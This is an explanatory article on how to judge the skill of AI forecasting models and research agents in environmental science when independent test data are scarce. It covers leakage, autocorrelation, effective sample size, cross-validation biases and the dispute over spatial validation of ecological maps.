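# Evaluating AI research assistants in environmental science when independent test data are scarce

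## What model skill is, and why independent test data are scarce

Environmental scientists study the atmosphere, oceans, rivers, ecosystems and the solid Earth mostly by observing them, because they can rarely run experiments on them. Many now work with AI research assistants, meaning AI systems that produce scientific results, including weather-forecasting networks and programs that run a whole study and draft the paper. To judge such a system, scientists compare its output with data that played no part in building it. Such data are scarce in environmental science, so it is hard to know how far to trust an assistant's results.

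### Three kinds of AI research assistant

A predictive model turns measurements into a forecast or a map. Such models are most advanced in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now issues forecasts from its AI model, AIFS, alongside those from its conventional system, which solves the equations of atmospheric physics. Google has a similar AI model, WeatherNext 3. In *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin (2026) judges that both AI models do well, and on some short-range measures better than the physics-based models they emulate. Emulators for longer timescales, such as ACE, appear to do well in limited situations.

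An agent that analyses data on request works differently. Its language model plans steps, writes and runs code, and acts on the results. *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System for Climate Science* (2025) describes one such agent, EarthLink. A scientist types a question in plain language, and EarthLink drafts several workflows, selects one, fetches climate-model output and observations, writes and debugs the code, and interprets the results. *ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 150 specialised tools and 30 databases that works in much the same way and ends by writing a report. *TianJi-Environ* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs air-chemistry simulations to test explanations of pollution. In a summer ozone case on the North China Plain, this agent found that airborne particles changed sunlight and the depth of the mixed air layer in the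 expected direction, but it rated the evidence on how ozone responds to cuts in nitrogen oxides as incomplete.

People outside research already use such agents. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that Sarika de Bruyn of the LEAP research centre described a resident who used LEAP's agent to argue that the neighbourhood faced more heat waves, and who won sprinkler caps for the local hydrants. Agents also help review literature. According to The Star's *AI ‘scientists’ help human ones answer urgent climate questions* (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to assess 79 papers on the Atlantic overturning circulation in 46 person-hours. The AI contributed 42% of the final text, under substantial expert oversight.

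A search system goes further by trying many analyses, scoring each one and keeping the best. Google's Empirical Research Assistant does this with computer programs, which it repeatedly alters, runs and scores. In *Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery*, Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider (2026) used it to build Flowracle, a forecasting system for snow-fed rivers, through a search covering a tree of 500 nodes. They wrote the paper themselves, but some systems also do the writing. Ying (2026), in *The AI scientist arrives*, describes one called The AI Scientist, which goes from hypothesis to manuscript. The survey *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026) describes the whole field as moving towards what it calls "AI Earth Scientists".

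These systems need different kinds of scrutiny. A forecast can be checked against later observations. An agent's report depends on a series of choices about data, methods and interpretation, any of which can be wrong even when the final figure looks reasonable. Search systems pose a further problem because the reported score is the best of many. Published scores also don't always measure the same thing. ClimAgent's reported gain of 40.21% over plain language models measures how rigorous and practical its solutions are, not whether its predictions come true.

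### Training, validation and test data

Training adjusts the numbers in a predictive model so that its output fits a set of examples, the training data. A close fit to those examples is weak evidence that the model will predict new cases well, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can also fit accidents in the data, such as measurement noise or one odd winter. Statisticians call this overfitting. To detect it, modellers hold some data back from training. They use one portion, the validation data, to choose among candidate models, and another, the test data, for a final measurement of the model they chose.

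When data are few, holding back a large block for testing leaves much less for training, so modellers usually use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, ten parts, train the model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. The average of the ten errors estimates the error on new data of the same kind.

scikit-learn's *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, from the documentation of a machine-learning software library, gives a small example. It fits polynomials to noisy samples from a known curve. A straight line (degree 1) is too stiff and has a cross-validated mean squared error of 0.408. A polynomial of degree 4 follows the curve almost perfectly, with an error of 0.0432. A polynomial of degree 15 has enough freedom to chase the noise, and its error is 182 million. The standard deviation of that last error across the parts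 is 546 million, three times the average. With ten parts, a ratio of three arises when a single part holds practically all the error. So the degree-15 curve probably did tolerably on nine parts and flew off on one, most likely at the edge of the range, where no training point held it in place.

Degree 4 is the clear choice here. Its error of 0.0432 is very slightly optimistic, because the modeller picked it for being the lowest of the three, and it may be lowest partly by luck. This hardly matters with three candidates but can matter a good deal with hundreds, which is why the test data must not be used to choose the model.

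Flowracle followed this scheme. The search program trained each candidate on earlier years and scored its predictions for later ones in three validation periods: 2011–2014, 2015–2017 and 2019–2020. The final system trained on data from 1981–2018. The researchers withheld the 2021–2025 data from the agents throughout and used them as the test.

### The skill score

An error has no meaning until there is something to compare it with. Anyone can forecast a dry day in the Atacama Desert and nearly always be right. Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy, which is closeness to the truth, from skill, which is how much better a model predicts than a stated baseline. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide from the World Meteorological Organization, lists the usual baselines: random chance, persistence (the forecast that nothing will change) and climatology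 (the long-term average for the place and season). The standard formula is

skill score = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model only as accurate as the baseline scores 0. Under the American Meteorological Society's glossary, a forecaster has some skill when the score is above 0. The score has no lower limit. With the straight line as the baseline, the degree-4 polynomial scores 1 − 0.0432/0.408, or 0.89, and the degree-15 polynomial scores about −446 million.

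For Flowracle the baseline is Bulletin 120, the official forecast of California's Department of Water Resources. On 1 April each system predicts how much water will run off from April to July. Flowracle's average absolute error was 0.10 million acre-feet and Bulletin 120's was 0.13, so the skill score is 1 − 0.10/0.13, or 0.23. (Both errors are rounded, so the true value could lie anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.30.)

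A model's skill score depends heavily on the choice of baseline and error measure. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues also report an R² of 0.97 for Flowracle and 0.95 for Bulletin 120 on the same 75 forecasts. R² is itself a skill score, based on squared errors, with the average of all the observations as its baseline. The two values fall short of 1 by 0.03 and 0.05, so Flowracle's squared error is 60% of Bulletin 120's, which gives it a skill of 0.40 over Bulletin 120. The same forecasts therefore yield 0.97, 0.40 or 0.23. The 0.97 is the least informative of these because its baseline assigns the same runoff to every river, large or small, and is easy to beat. The paper's headline figures use another measure, which scores the forecast range as well as its middle, and show error reductions of 36% in February, 18% in March and 27% in April.

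### What makes test data independent

A skill score predicts how a model will do on new cases only if the test data are independent. Test data are independent if neither they nor anything closely tied to them influenced how the model was built or chosen.

Test data can lose their independence in several ways, all known as leakage. The most obvious is when a test record also appears in the training data. Similarity between records is harder to notice. Today's river level resembles yesterday's, and one valley's snowpack resembles the next valley's, so a model trained on one has in effect seen much of the other. This similarity also means that a test set contains fewer independent pieces of information than it has rows, and statisticians call this smaller number the effective sample size. Leakage also occurs when a researcher checks the test score, adjusts the model and checks again, which turns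 the test data into validation data.

In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) told graduating students that the first principle of science is not to fool yourself, and that you are the easiest person to fool. He also said that a finished theory should get something right beyond the facts that suggested it. An independent test applies this standard to a predictive model by checking its predictions against data that were not used to build it.

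Flowracle's test does well by this definition, though it is small. It covers 23 river basins over five years, which gives 115 forecasts for each issue date. But the basins are close together and have similar winters, so the test is closer to five independent trials than to 115. The paper's confidence intervals describe how the advantage varies between basins within those five years, but cannot show how it would vary in a different five years. However, the five years were unusually demanding. The 2021 drought brought less total runoff than any year in the training record, and 2023 brought the largest April snowpack in the Sierra Nevada in over seven decades, so the test included conditions the model had not trained on.

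The researchers told their agent to study the leading entries in a 2024 forecasting competition run by the U.S. Bureau of Reclamation, and the agent took its type of model from them. The competition falls inside the test period, so knowledge of what had recently worked on western rivers may have guided the design, even though no flow data from the test years did. The effect is probably minor, but withholding the test data does not rule it out.

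### Why such data are scarce

Every weather forecast can be tested within days. In *Experts*, a set of interviews for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Tandon, 2026), Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office explained that abundant observations allow quick and rigorous evaluation at short timescales, while climate projections concern conditions outside the observational record. William Collins of the University of East Anglia called the lack of data about the future the field's central challenge at the moment.

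Independent test data are scarce partly because there is only one Earth, so nobody can double the carbon dioxide on one planet and leave another unchanged for comparison. *The Algorithmic Planet* (Michalak and Platt, 2026) gives this as a reason why scientists still debate even the climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling would cause. The same problem occurs at much smaller scales. Satellites can show whether an aircraft left a condensation trail, which gives a predictive model plenty of examples to learn from. But no instrument can observe the same sky without the aircraft, so estimates of how much the trail warmed the planet come from approximate physical models.

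Records are also short. The Californian data cover 45 years, from 1981 to 2025, so they contain only about four examples of a swing that takes ten years, and the modeller needs some of those for training. Detailed satellite records are often even shorter. The problem is worst for extreme events. A flood with a 2% chance of occurring in any year is missing from about 45% of 40-year records.

Test data are also scarce because instruments cover little of the world's land and are unevenly distributed. To learn how much carbon dioxide land takes up or gives off, scientists rely on flux towers, each of which measures the exchange over roughly one square kilometre. Michalak and Platt put the number of towers at about a thousand worldwide, with some regions and ecosystems very poorly represented. Together, the towers cover about a thousand of some 149 million square kilometres of land. Scientists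 don't choose the sites at random, but tend to build field stations where they have road access, power and funding. If a model predicts well at towers left out of its training, that shows it works in the kinds of places that get towers, but its performance in a remote tropical forest may be quite different.

Many datasets treated as observations are partly model output. No network of instruments covers the whole atmosphere, so scientists use reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather made by running a forecasting model over the historical period and repeatedly correcting it towards the measurements. Where measurements are sparse, a reanalysis is mostly model output. Many atmospheric emulators train on a reanalysis called ERA5. Testing them on other years of ERA5 rewards them for reproducing any errors they learned from it. One attempt to avoid this, singled out by RealClimate (2024),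 is GraphDOP, which learns directly from raw observations. River forecasting has the same problem. Flowracle's target is the flow that would pass a gauge if there were no dams or diversions upstream. Nobody can measure that flow, so the Department of Water Resources estimates it, and the department also issues the baseline forecast.

Finally, because the climate is changing, even a large, clean test set from the past may describe the wrong conditions. Gavin reports on AIMIP, a project that compares atmospheric emulators based on ERA5. The emulators work well on the short forecasts they were designed for, but when testers raise ocean temperatures uniformly, the responses differ widely and are mostly unreliable. Gavin's explanation is that tomorrow usually resembles today in past data, so the emulators learn to predict persistence. When the ocean suddenly warms, they keep predicting conditions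 close to the previous day's, whereas a physics-based model would warm up. A test on ordinary past weather would hardly expose this fault, because persistence is a decent forecast in those conditions.

Computers can generate millions of simulated events, which could fill some of these gaps. Michalak and Platt see a use for them but caution that establishing whether they represent real events is not trivial.

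### The contrast with mathematics

Mathematicians do not face this shortage because they can use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies every step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic. If an AI system writes a proof and the checker accepts it, the theorem holds for every case it covers, including cases that nobody has examined. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its readers think it means, but nobody has to collect test data. A skill score, by contrast, is always an estimate from a sample, and data from the next flood can change it.

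The difference may also affect how good the agents are. At the Columbia event, the computational scientist Stephan Hoyer said the most valuable training tasks are ones with verifiable answers, such as code that must pass its tests or mathematics that a program can check. He said agents have improved much less on tasks where the measure of success is fuzzy. If he is right, their record in mathematics is a poor guide to their reliability in ecology or climate science.

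Some environmental work can be checked much as mathematics can. Gavin describes how Koldunov and colleagues used agents to translate a full ocean model into a modern programming framework. A programmer can run the old and new code side by side as often as needed. Likewise, anyone with the original simulator can generate new cases to test its emulator. These checks show whether two programs agree, but only measurements can show whether either agrees with the ocean. Ignacio Lopez-Gomez, one of Flowracle's makers, argued at the Columbia event that agents will build trust because they make tests and verification so easy to write. That is plausible for errors in code, but easily written tests help less with a seasonal forecast, where each new test case takes a year to arrive.

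## Correlation in time and the effective number of observations

Successive monthly values resemble each other, so a year of them provides far fewer than twelve independent tests. Statistical formulas can estimate the effective number of observations. A correlation that would be convincing in 480 independent monthly values can easily arise by chance in 480 months of sea temperatures. If neighboring months are split between the training and test data, a model with no forecasting ability can also get a nearly perfect score.

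### What a correlated record is worth

Climate scientists usually work with anomalies, meaning departures from the normal value for the time of year. The lag-one autocorrelation, r, is the correlation between each anomaly and the next. If r is 0, this month's anomaly doesn't help predict next month's. If r is 0.9 and this month is 1°C warmer than normal, next month will tend to be 0.9°C warmer than normal.

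Persistence of this kind makes an average less certain. Independent errors partly cancel when a researcher averages them, but a warm month brings warm neighbours, so the errors tend to fall on the same side. *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) credits Bartlett, in 1935, with the idea of replacing the number of observations by an effective sample size. The general formula for a mean, as given in *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), is

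effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

Here n is the number of observations, ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. In the simplest kind of persistence the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every step, so ρ₁ = r, ρ₂ = r², ρ₃ = r³ and so on. For a long record the sum then comes to r/(1 − r), and the formula reduces to

effective sample size for a mean = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

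With 480 months (40 years) and r = 0.9, this gives 480 × 0.1/1.9, or about 25.

A correlation between two series loses less. Researchers calculate it from the products of paired anomalies, and if the two series are unrelated, products k months apart correlate at (r₁r₂)ᵏ. Putting r₁r₂ in place of r gives the version used in climate papers such as *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall*:

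effective sample size for a correlation = n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂)

If r is 0.9 in both series, 480 months of data are equivalent to 480 × 0.19/1.81, or about 50, independent observations. If one series has no autocorrelation, the effective number stays at 480 however persistent the other series is. The effective number falls quickly when r is high in both series. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) gives the variance of the estimated correlation as 9.53 times its value without autocorrelation when r is 0.9 in both series, and 19.51 times when r is 0.95. At 0.95, 480 months would be equivalent to about 25 independent observations.

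To check whether a correlation c could be chance, a researcher calculates t = c√[(n − 2)/(1 − c²)] and looks it up in a standard table. With n = 480, any c above about 0.09 passes the usual 5% test. If autocorrelation reduces the effective n to 50, the threshold rises to about 0.28. A researcher who ignored the autocorrelation and kept the 0.09 threshold would find a "significant" correlation between two unrelated series about half the time.

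Both short formulas depend on conditions that environmental records often fail to meet. The series must be stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelation stay the same throughout. A warming trend violates this, and two series that both trend upwards will correlate for that reason alone, so researchers usually remove trends first. The autocorrelation must also shrink by the same factor at each step. El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to be followed by its cold counterpart, La Niña, so temperatures a year or two apart can correlate negatively. A formula that uses only r can then give a result that is too high or too low. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a test that uses the correlations at every lag instead. But with a finite record the estimated variance is sometimes negative,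 which is impossible, and the usual fix is to use the value for independent data. The figure of 50 is therefore rough, but far closer to the truth than 480.

### How a random split rewards interpolation

Suppose a modeller wants to predict Pacific temperatures six months ahead from current ocean conditions, and holds back a random tenth of 480 months of data for testing. If June 1997, when a large El Niño was building, is a test month, the chance that May and July 1997 are both in the training data is about 81%.

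The model has to predict June's temperature from the conditions of December 1996. Its training data pair the conditions of November 1996 with May's temperature and those of January 1997 with July's. December's conditions were much like November's and January's, so a flexible model predicts a temperature between May's and July's, which is nearly right. The model is only interpolating, and it relies on a July temperature that no forecaster could have had in December, so its accuracy here doesn't show that it can predict an El Niño half a year ahead.

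The gain can be large. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of r = 0.9 with each month of separation, the best estimate of a month's value from its two neighbours has an error variance of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²), or 10.5% of the total variance. This is a skill score of 0.90 against climatology. The best possible six-month forecast from the series' own past has a skill score of only r¹², or 0.28.

Tippett (2010), in *Pitfalls of cross validation*, predicted monthly Pacific sea-surface temperatures for 1982–2009 from those six months earlier. He reduced the temperature maps to a set of recurring patterns and used cross-validation to choose how many to keep. When he left out one month at a time, the best model used 66 patterns and its average correlation with the observations was 0.64. When he left out a whole year at a time, the best model used 6 patterns and the correlation was 0.42. The split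 therefore affected the choice of model as well as its score. With only 28 years in the record, a model with 66 patterns could fit each year separately, and leaving out one month kept the other eleven months of that year in the training data. Even the 0.42 is probably a little high, because the same cross-validation chose the number of patterns.

Random splits are sometimes appropriate. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) shows that the bias arises when a prediction and its target are more closely related in the cross-validation than they will be when someone uses the model. If the task is to fill in missing months of an old record, the neighbouring observations will be available in use too, so a random split is a fair test.

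### Splitting by time

The simplest remedy is to train on the early years and test on the later ones, as in Flowracle. This matches how people use a forecast. But it leaves most of the record untested, and the result depends heavily on what happened in the last few years.

In a chronological split, the last training months are still correlated with the first test months, so careful modellers leave a gap between them. With a month-to-month correlation of r = 0.9, the correlation across the gap falls to 0.28 after 12 months and 0.08 after 24. The gap should also be at least as long as the forecast. Otherwise the last training examples, which pair ocean conditions in one month with temperatures up to two years later, include temperatures from the test period.

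Panahi and Bracco (2026), in *LatENSO v1.0*, combined gaps with cross-validation. Their AI system forecasts El Niño by compressing monthly maps of the tropical Pacific into 32 numbers and predicting from those. They divided 1981–2024 into four test periods of about 11 years, left a 24-month gap between each period and its training data, and refitted the forecasting part of the system each time. Every year served as test data once. For three of the four periods, the training data included later years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. They also fitted the compression step only once, on the full record, including the test years. That step wasn't trained to forecast, so the effect is probably small, but a stricter test would refit it each time too.

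Leaving out one year at a time, as Tippett did, is a compromise for short records. Where the year starts matters because El Niño usually peaks around December, and a calendar year cuts the event in half. A year that runs from spring to spring keeps more of each event on one side of the split between training and test data. Ecologists face a similar choice in space, where nearby sites can fall on both sides of the split.

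A good split gives a fair score but doesn't show how much luck affected it. Forecasters estimate this with the block bootstrap, which Künsch described in 1989. An ordinary bootstrap draws random observations from the test data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. Drawing single months would treat them as independent and make the uncertainty look too small. The block bootstrap draws whole stretches, such as years, so the months within each stretch stay in order. Longer blocks preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to draw from. One-year blocks may be too short for a La Niña that lasts three winters.

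Panahi and Bracco bootstrapped in year-long blocks and scored competing models on the same drawn years. Their better forecasting method had an average correlation of 0.673 with the observations over lead times of 1–18 months. Two rival systems that also used data from other oceans had 0.685 and 0.667, and the bootstrap showed no clear difference among the three. Their other method scored 0.819 at detecting El Niños above 1°C at leads of 10–18 months, against 0.752–0.767 for the reference models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval for its advantage over each reference model included zero. Forty-four years contain only about ten El Niños of that size, so even a gap of 0.05 or more can be luck.

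### When cross-validation understates skill

Cross-validation can also err in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster has no useful predictor and simply forecasts each year's rainfall as the mean of all the other years. If the observations are y₁ to yₙ, with mean ȳ, the forecast for year i is

(nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1) = ȳ − (yᵢ − ȳ)/(n − 1)

The forecast for each year is the mean of the other years, so a wet year gets a slightly drier forecast and a dry year gets a slightly wetter one. With 30 years, a year 29 mm wetter than average gets a forecast 1 mm drier than average. The forecast is a straight-line function of the observation with a negative slope, so its correlation with the observations is exactly −1, however small the shifts are. They have little effect on a skill score based on squared error, which is 1 − (30/29)², or −0.07.

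Barnston and van den Dool explained this effect in 1993, after finding strongly negative correlations where a correlation of zero would have been reasonable. A later article in the Science and Technology Infusion Climate Bulletin recommends withholding two randomly chosen years along with the test year, which weakens the effect. Tippett showed that leaving out a longer block and predicting its middle year also helps, though forecast errors grow because less training data remains.

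The problem affects machine learning too. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) trained standard models on random data, where a fair test should give 0.5 on the same detection scale. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, averaged 0.23, while more flexible random forests averaged 0.48 because their predictions were further from the training mean. The bias therefore favours models with weaker restraints on overfitting. They propose dropping one training case of the opposite class whenever a case is held out, which keeps the training mean constant. On four published medical analyses, this raised scores by only about 0.005 to 0.02, so the effect is usually small for models with real skill.

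Larger test blocks don't necessarily remove this bias. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) proves that when the forecast is the training mean, the correlation is negative for any number of equal parts unless every part has the same mean. It equals minus the standard deviation of the parts' means divided by the standard deviation of all the observations. In a persistent series, the means of unbroken blocks of years vary more than those of random groups. Splitting by time removes the advantage of interpolation but can therefore make the bias worse, so modellers who split this way should report squared-error skill alongside the correlation.

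### Retrospective El Niño forecasts under stricter tests

Many published estimates of El Niño forecasting skill come from retrospective tests, in which a model "forecasts" past years. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) examines how one routine step inflates these estimates. Physics-based climate models drift towards their own average climate as a forecast runs, so forecasters subtract each model's average error. In many studies, researchers calculate that average from the test years, which a forecaster working in real time couldn't do.

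Risbey and colleagues corrected nine such models' forecasts for 1999–2016 by a fair method, which used only forecasts from 1982–1998, and an unfair one, which used the test period. They then counted how often each version was closer to the observed temperature. At a lead of six months, the unfair version was closer in 80% of the comparisons for four of the models. For one of these four, forecasts corrected by the fair method were on average about 1°C too warm, twice the 0.5°C anomaly that defines an El Niño. Two models among the best under the unfair method were among the worst under the fair one.

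Cross-validation did not solve the problem. Leaving out up to seven years around each forecast when calculating the correction barely changed the results, because the remaining years still came from the test period and shared its climate. For the same reason, the *Bulletin* article, which withheld three years at a time, could not detect a change in model error from one period to the next. This helps explain why it found that correlations fell by only about 0.03.

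The 80% figure overstates the disadvantage of a forecaster who keeps the correction up to date. When Risbey and colleagues recalculated the correction from all forecasts before each start date, or from a moving window of recent ones, the models did better than with the fixed 1982–1998 correction. Most were still no more skilful than a simple linear regression.

The results for the start of an El Niño were even less stable. The test period contained only about half a dozen such forecasts, and the physics-based models beat the regression at every lead time. The advantage disappeared when the team swapped the training and test periods. The models happened to drift warmer in the later period, which helped them predict warming, and colder in the earlier one. The pattern reversed for La Niña.

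However, skill can fall after publication even if the earlier figure was not inflated. *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11* (Barnston, Tippett and colleagues, 2012) evaluated the forecasts that 20 models had issued in real time. Their skill was somewhat lower than that reported for less advanced models in the 1980s and 1990s. Retrospective forecasts for 1981–2011 showed that 2002–11 was a harder period to predict. With so few events, it can be hard to tell whether a drop in skill reflects a difficult decade or an inflated earlier score.

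### How many events AI forecasts face

AI seasonal forecasts face the same limits. *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model* (Antonio, Strommen and Christensen, 2025) compares GenCast, an AI weather model designed for forecasts of up to about two weeks, with SEAS5, the European Centre's physics-based seasonal system. The study ran GenCast from each November to the end of February. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, GenCast's correlation with the observations was 0.37 and SEAS5's was 0.25.

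Antonio and colleagues sensibly used the number of years as the sample size. They describe a 20-year period, but start dates from 2004 to 2024 would give 21 winters. The threshold for their one-sided 5% test is 0.378 with 20 winters and 0.369 with 21, so whether the correlation of 0.37 passes depends on one winter. The 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, which includes SEAS5's 0.25.

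GenCast had also trained on the years up to 2018. Antonio and colleagues argue that the earlier winters still count as new because the model was trained to predict 12 hours ahead, not four months. This is reasonable, since a forecast soon departs from the actual weather, but only the six winters from 2019 are certain to be new. With six winters, a correlation would have to exceed 0.73 to pass the same test.

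Agents that build their own forecasting models face a similarly small test. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve agents observations of the Pacific for 1980–2014 and six hours to build an El Niño model. They then scored each model on hidden tests, with forecasts for 2015–2024 making up 40% of the score. Six agents beat a published model on the combined score. The test decade has 120 months but only eight winters with an El Niño or La Niña, and three of those belonged to one long La Niña, which leaves about six separate episodes. The agents' forecasts could well rank differently in another decade.

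The method in *Entropic learning enables skilful forecasts of ENSO phase* (2025) correctly forecast six of the same eight winters two years ahead. Even if the eight were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 35% to 97%. *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (2026) uses an even smaller test. Its model was trained on 1993–2020 and retained skill for more than a year ahead in the following five years, which provide about 365 five-day averages but only one El Niño, in 2023/24.

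Small samples also make it hard to show that a complex model is better than a simple one. *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) found that a few past values of a single Pacific temperature index give substantial skill, and that more complex models bring no systematic improvement. Either the index already contains most of what is predictable, or the record is too short to reveal the rest. *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much data would be enough, by training a generative AI model on El Niño records of different lengths. With 60 months, the model partly copied its training data even though a standard check still looked acceptable. With 720 months, about the length of the observational record, results still varied considerably with the sample. They stabilized only after a few thousand months, and collecting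 5,000 months of observations would take more than 400 years.

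## Correlation in space and the dispute over how to test maps

Ecologists who map forests or soil animals usually have measurements from a few well-studied places and need predictions everywhere else. Nearby places resemble each other, so a test on randomly held-out measurements mostly measures how well a model predicts near existing data. For several published maps, the score drops by half or more when the test points are further from the training data. Ecologists and statisticians have argued for years over which score describes the map's accuracy. The answer depends on how far the map's pixels are from the training data and how similar they are to it.

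### From field samples to a map

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual mapping workflow. A team takes field measurements of whatever it wants to map, such as the number of plant species in a plot. It then collects predictors, which are variables such as rainfall, elevation and vegetation colour that satellites and climate datasets supply for the whole area. A model learns how the measurements relate to the predictors at the sampled places, then predicts a value for every pixel. The most popular choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

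The field measurements behind a global map seldom come from one planned survey. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, note that most teams merge existing databases, so the samples are concentrated in Europe and North America and, within those continents, around a few intensively studied sites. They compared the distance from each sample to the nearest other sample with the distance from each point on land to the nearest sample. For a random sample of the globe, the two sets of distances are similar. In the three global datasets they examined, the distances between samples were far shorter than the distances from land to samples.

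Suppose a team has ten clusters of 20 plots, with a few hundred metres between plots in a cluster and hundreds of kilometres between clusters. If the team holds out a random tenth of the plots, each held-out plot still has about 17 of the other 19 plots in its cluster in the training data. The test then measures how accurate predictions are a few hundred metres from a training plot, although most of the map lies many kilometres from any plot.

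### Scores near and far from the training data

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured the effect using inventories of 11.8 million trees in logging concessions across five central African countries. They converted the tree measurements into above-ground biomass, averaged it over 1-km pixels, and trained a random forest on 28,225 of these pixels with nine satellite and 27 environmental variables. A random ten-part cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%.

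Biomass in these forests is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km. Ploton and colleagues therefore grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out a whole cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Simply predicting the training average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes, so the model's squared-error skill over that baseline was 1 − (77.5/82)², or 0.11. (R² in this study is the squared correlation between predictions and observations, which is why it differs a little from the skill score.)

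They also held out single pixels and removed all training pixels within a chosen radius. R² was 0.50 with no radius, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km. A second random forest, given only latitude and longitude, did about as well at every radius. The satellite and environmental variables could also predict a pixel's coordinates to within about 25 km, so the first model probably relied on location too. The mix of rainfall, temperature and elevation nearly identifies a place, and the model can then reproduce the biomass of nearby training pixels. It can therefore score well near the plots even if the predictors have almost no relation to biomass.

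Modellers often check whether a model's errors form a spatial pattern, but that check would have missed this, because the errors from the random cross-validation in central Africa showed no such pattern. Nowosad, Meyer and Schmidinger (2026) give another reason for caution in *Using Moran's I for assessing residual spatial autocorrelation in machine learning models*. In their simulations, the usual statistic for such patterns mostly reflected the arrangement of the test set and carried little information about errors across the whole map.

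Global maps show similar gaps. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), van den Hoogen and colleagues mapped nematodes, tiny soil worms, from 6,759 samples. Their random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.86, but a model that Ploton and colleagues fitted to the same data using only coordinates reached 0.80. In *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models* (2023), Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues re-examined the nematode map and a map of specific leaf area, a leaf's area divided by its dry mass. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) report in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* that R² for nematodes was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 with spatial ones, while R² for specific leaf area was 0.62 and 0.30. The 0.46 for nematodes is far below the original 0.86,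 which also came from random splits, so other choices in building and scoring the model must also shift the result substantially.

### Spatial blocking and the case against it

Roberts and colleagues in 2017, and later Ploton and colleagues, concluded that a test point counts as new only if it is independent of the training data. In practice, this means separating test and training points by more than the range of the autocorrelation. Modellers estimate that range from a variogram, which plots how much pairs of measurements differ against the distance between them. The range is the distance at which the curve levels out. Modellers then hold out whole blocks or clusters of that size, or remove the training points within a buffer around each test point.

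Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the premise. They define a map's accuracy as a fixed quantity, the error over all N of its pixels:

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (prediction − truth)²]

Nobody knows the true value at every pixel, but a team can estimate the map's average squared error from a probability sample, in which test locations are drawn at random from the whole area, each with a known chance of selection. If the chances are equal, the average squared error at the sampled locations is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map, much as a random poll estimates a national vote. Autocorrelation does not invalidate the estimate, because the randomness comes from the choice of locations. Some test points will fall near training points, but in about the same proportion as the map's pixels do. Sampling theory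 also gives a valid confidence interval.

On this view, blocking tests the wrong predictions because it keeps only those far from the training data, which are the hardest. Climate and soil change with distance, so removing a region from the training data also removes its environmental conditions. The model then has to extrapolate to conditions that its training data would include in actual use.

Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km rectangle in the Amazon as the truth. They trained random forests on 500 of its pixels with 28 predictors, and repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the pixels. Separate random test samples gave unbiased estimates of the error that varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training pixels were random or evenly spaced, but understated the error when they were clustered. Both spatial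 cross-validation methods overstated the error, and the buffered one did so severely in every case.

The size of the buffer explains much of this. With 500 randomly placed training pixels, a point in the rectangle lies on average about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered test removed all training pixels within 350 km of each test point, and a circle of that radius covers a quarter of the region. The test therefore measured how well the model predicts more than 350 km from its training data, which this map hardly ever required.

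The rebuttal is convincing about accuracy, but it doesn't refute all the African findings. In their buffered test, Ploton and colleagues discarded any pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, and R² still dropped to zero. This filtering reduces extrapolation but doesn't rule it out, because a range check can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. The coordinates-only model is stronger evidence, because it matched the full model even without a buffer. That result concerns whether the predictors carry information about biomass, which we can't determine from an accuracy figure for the map.

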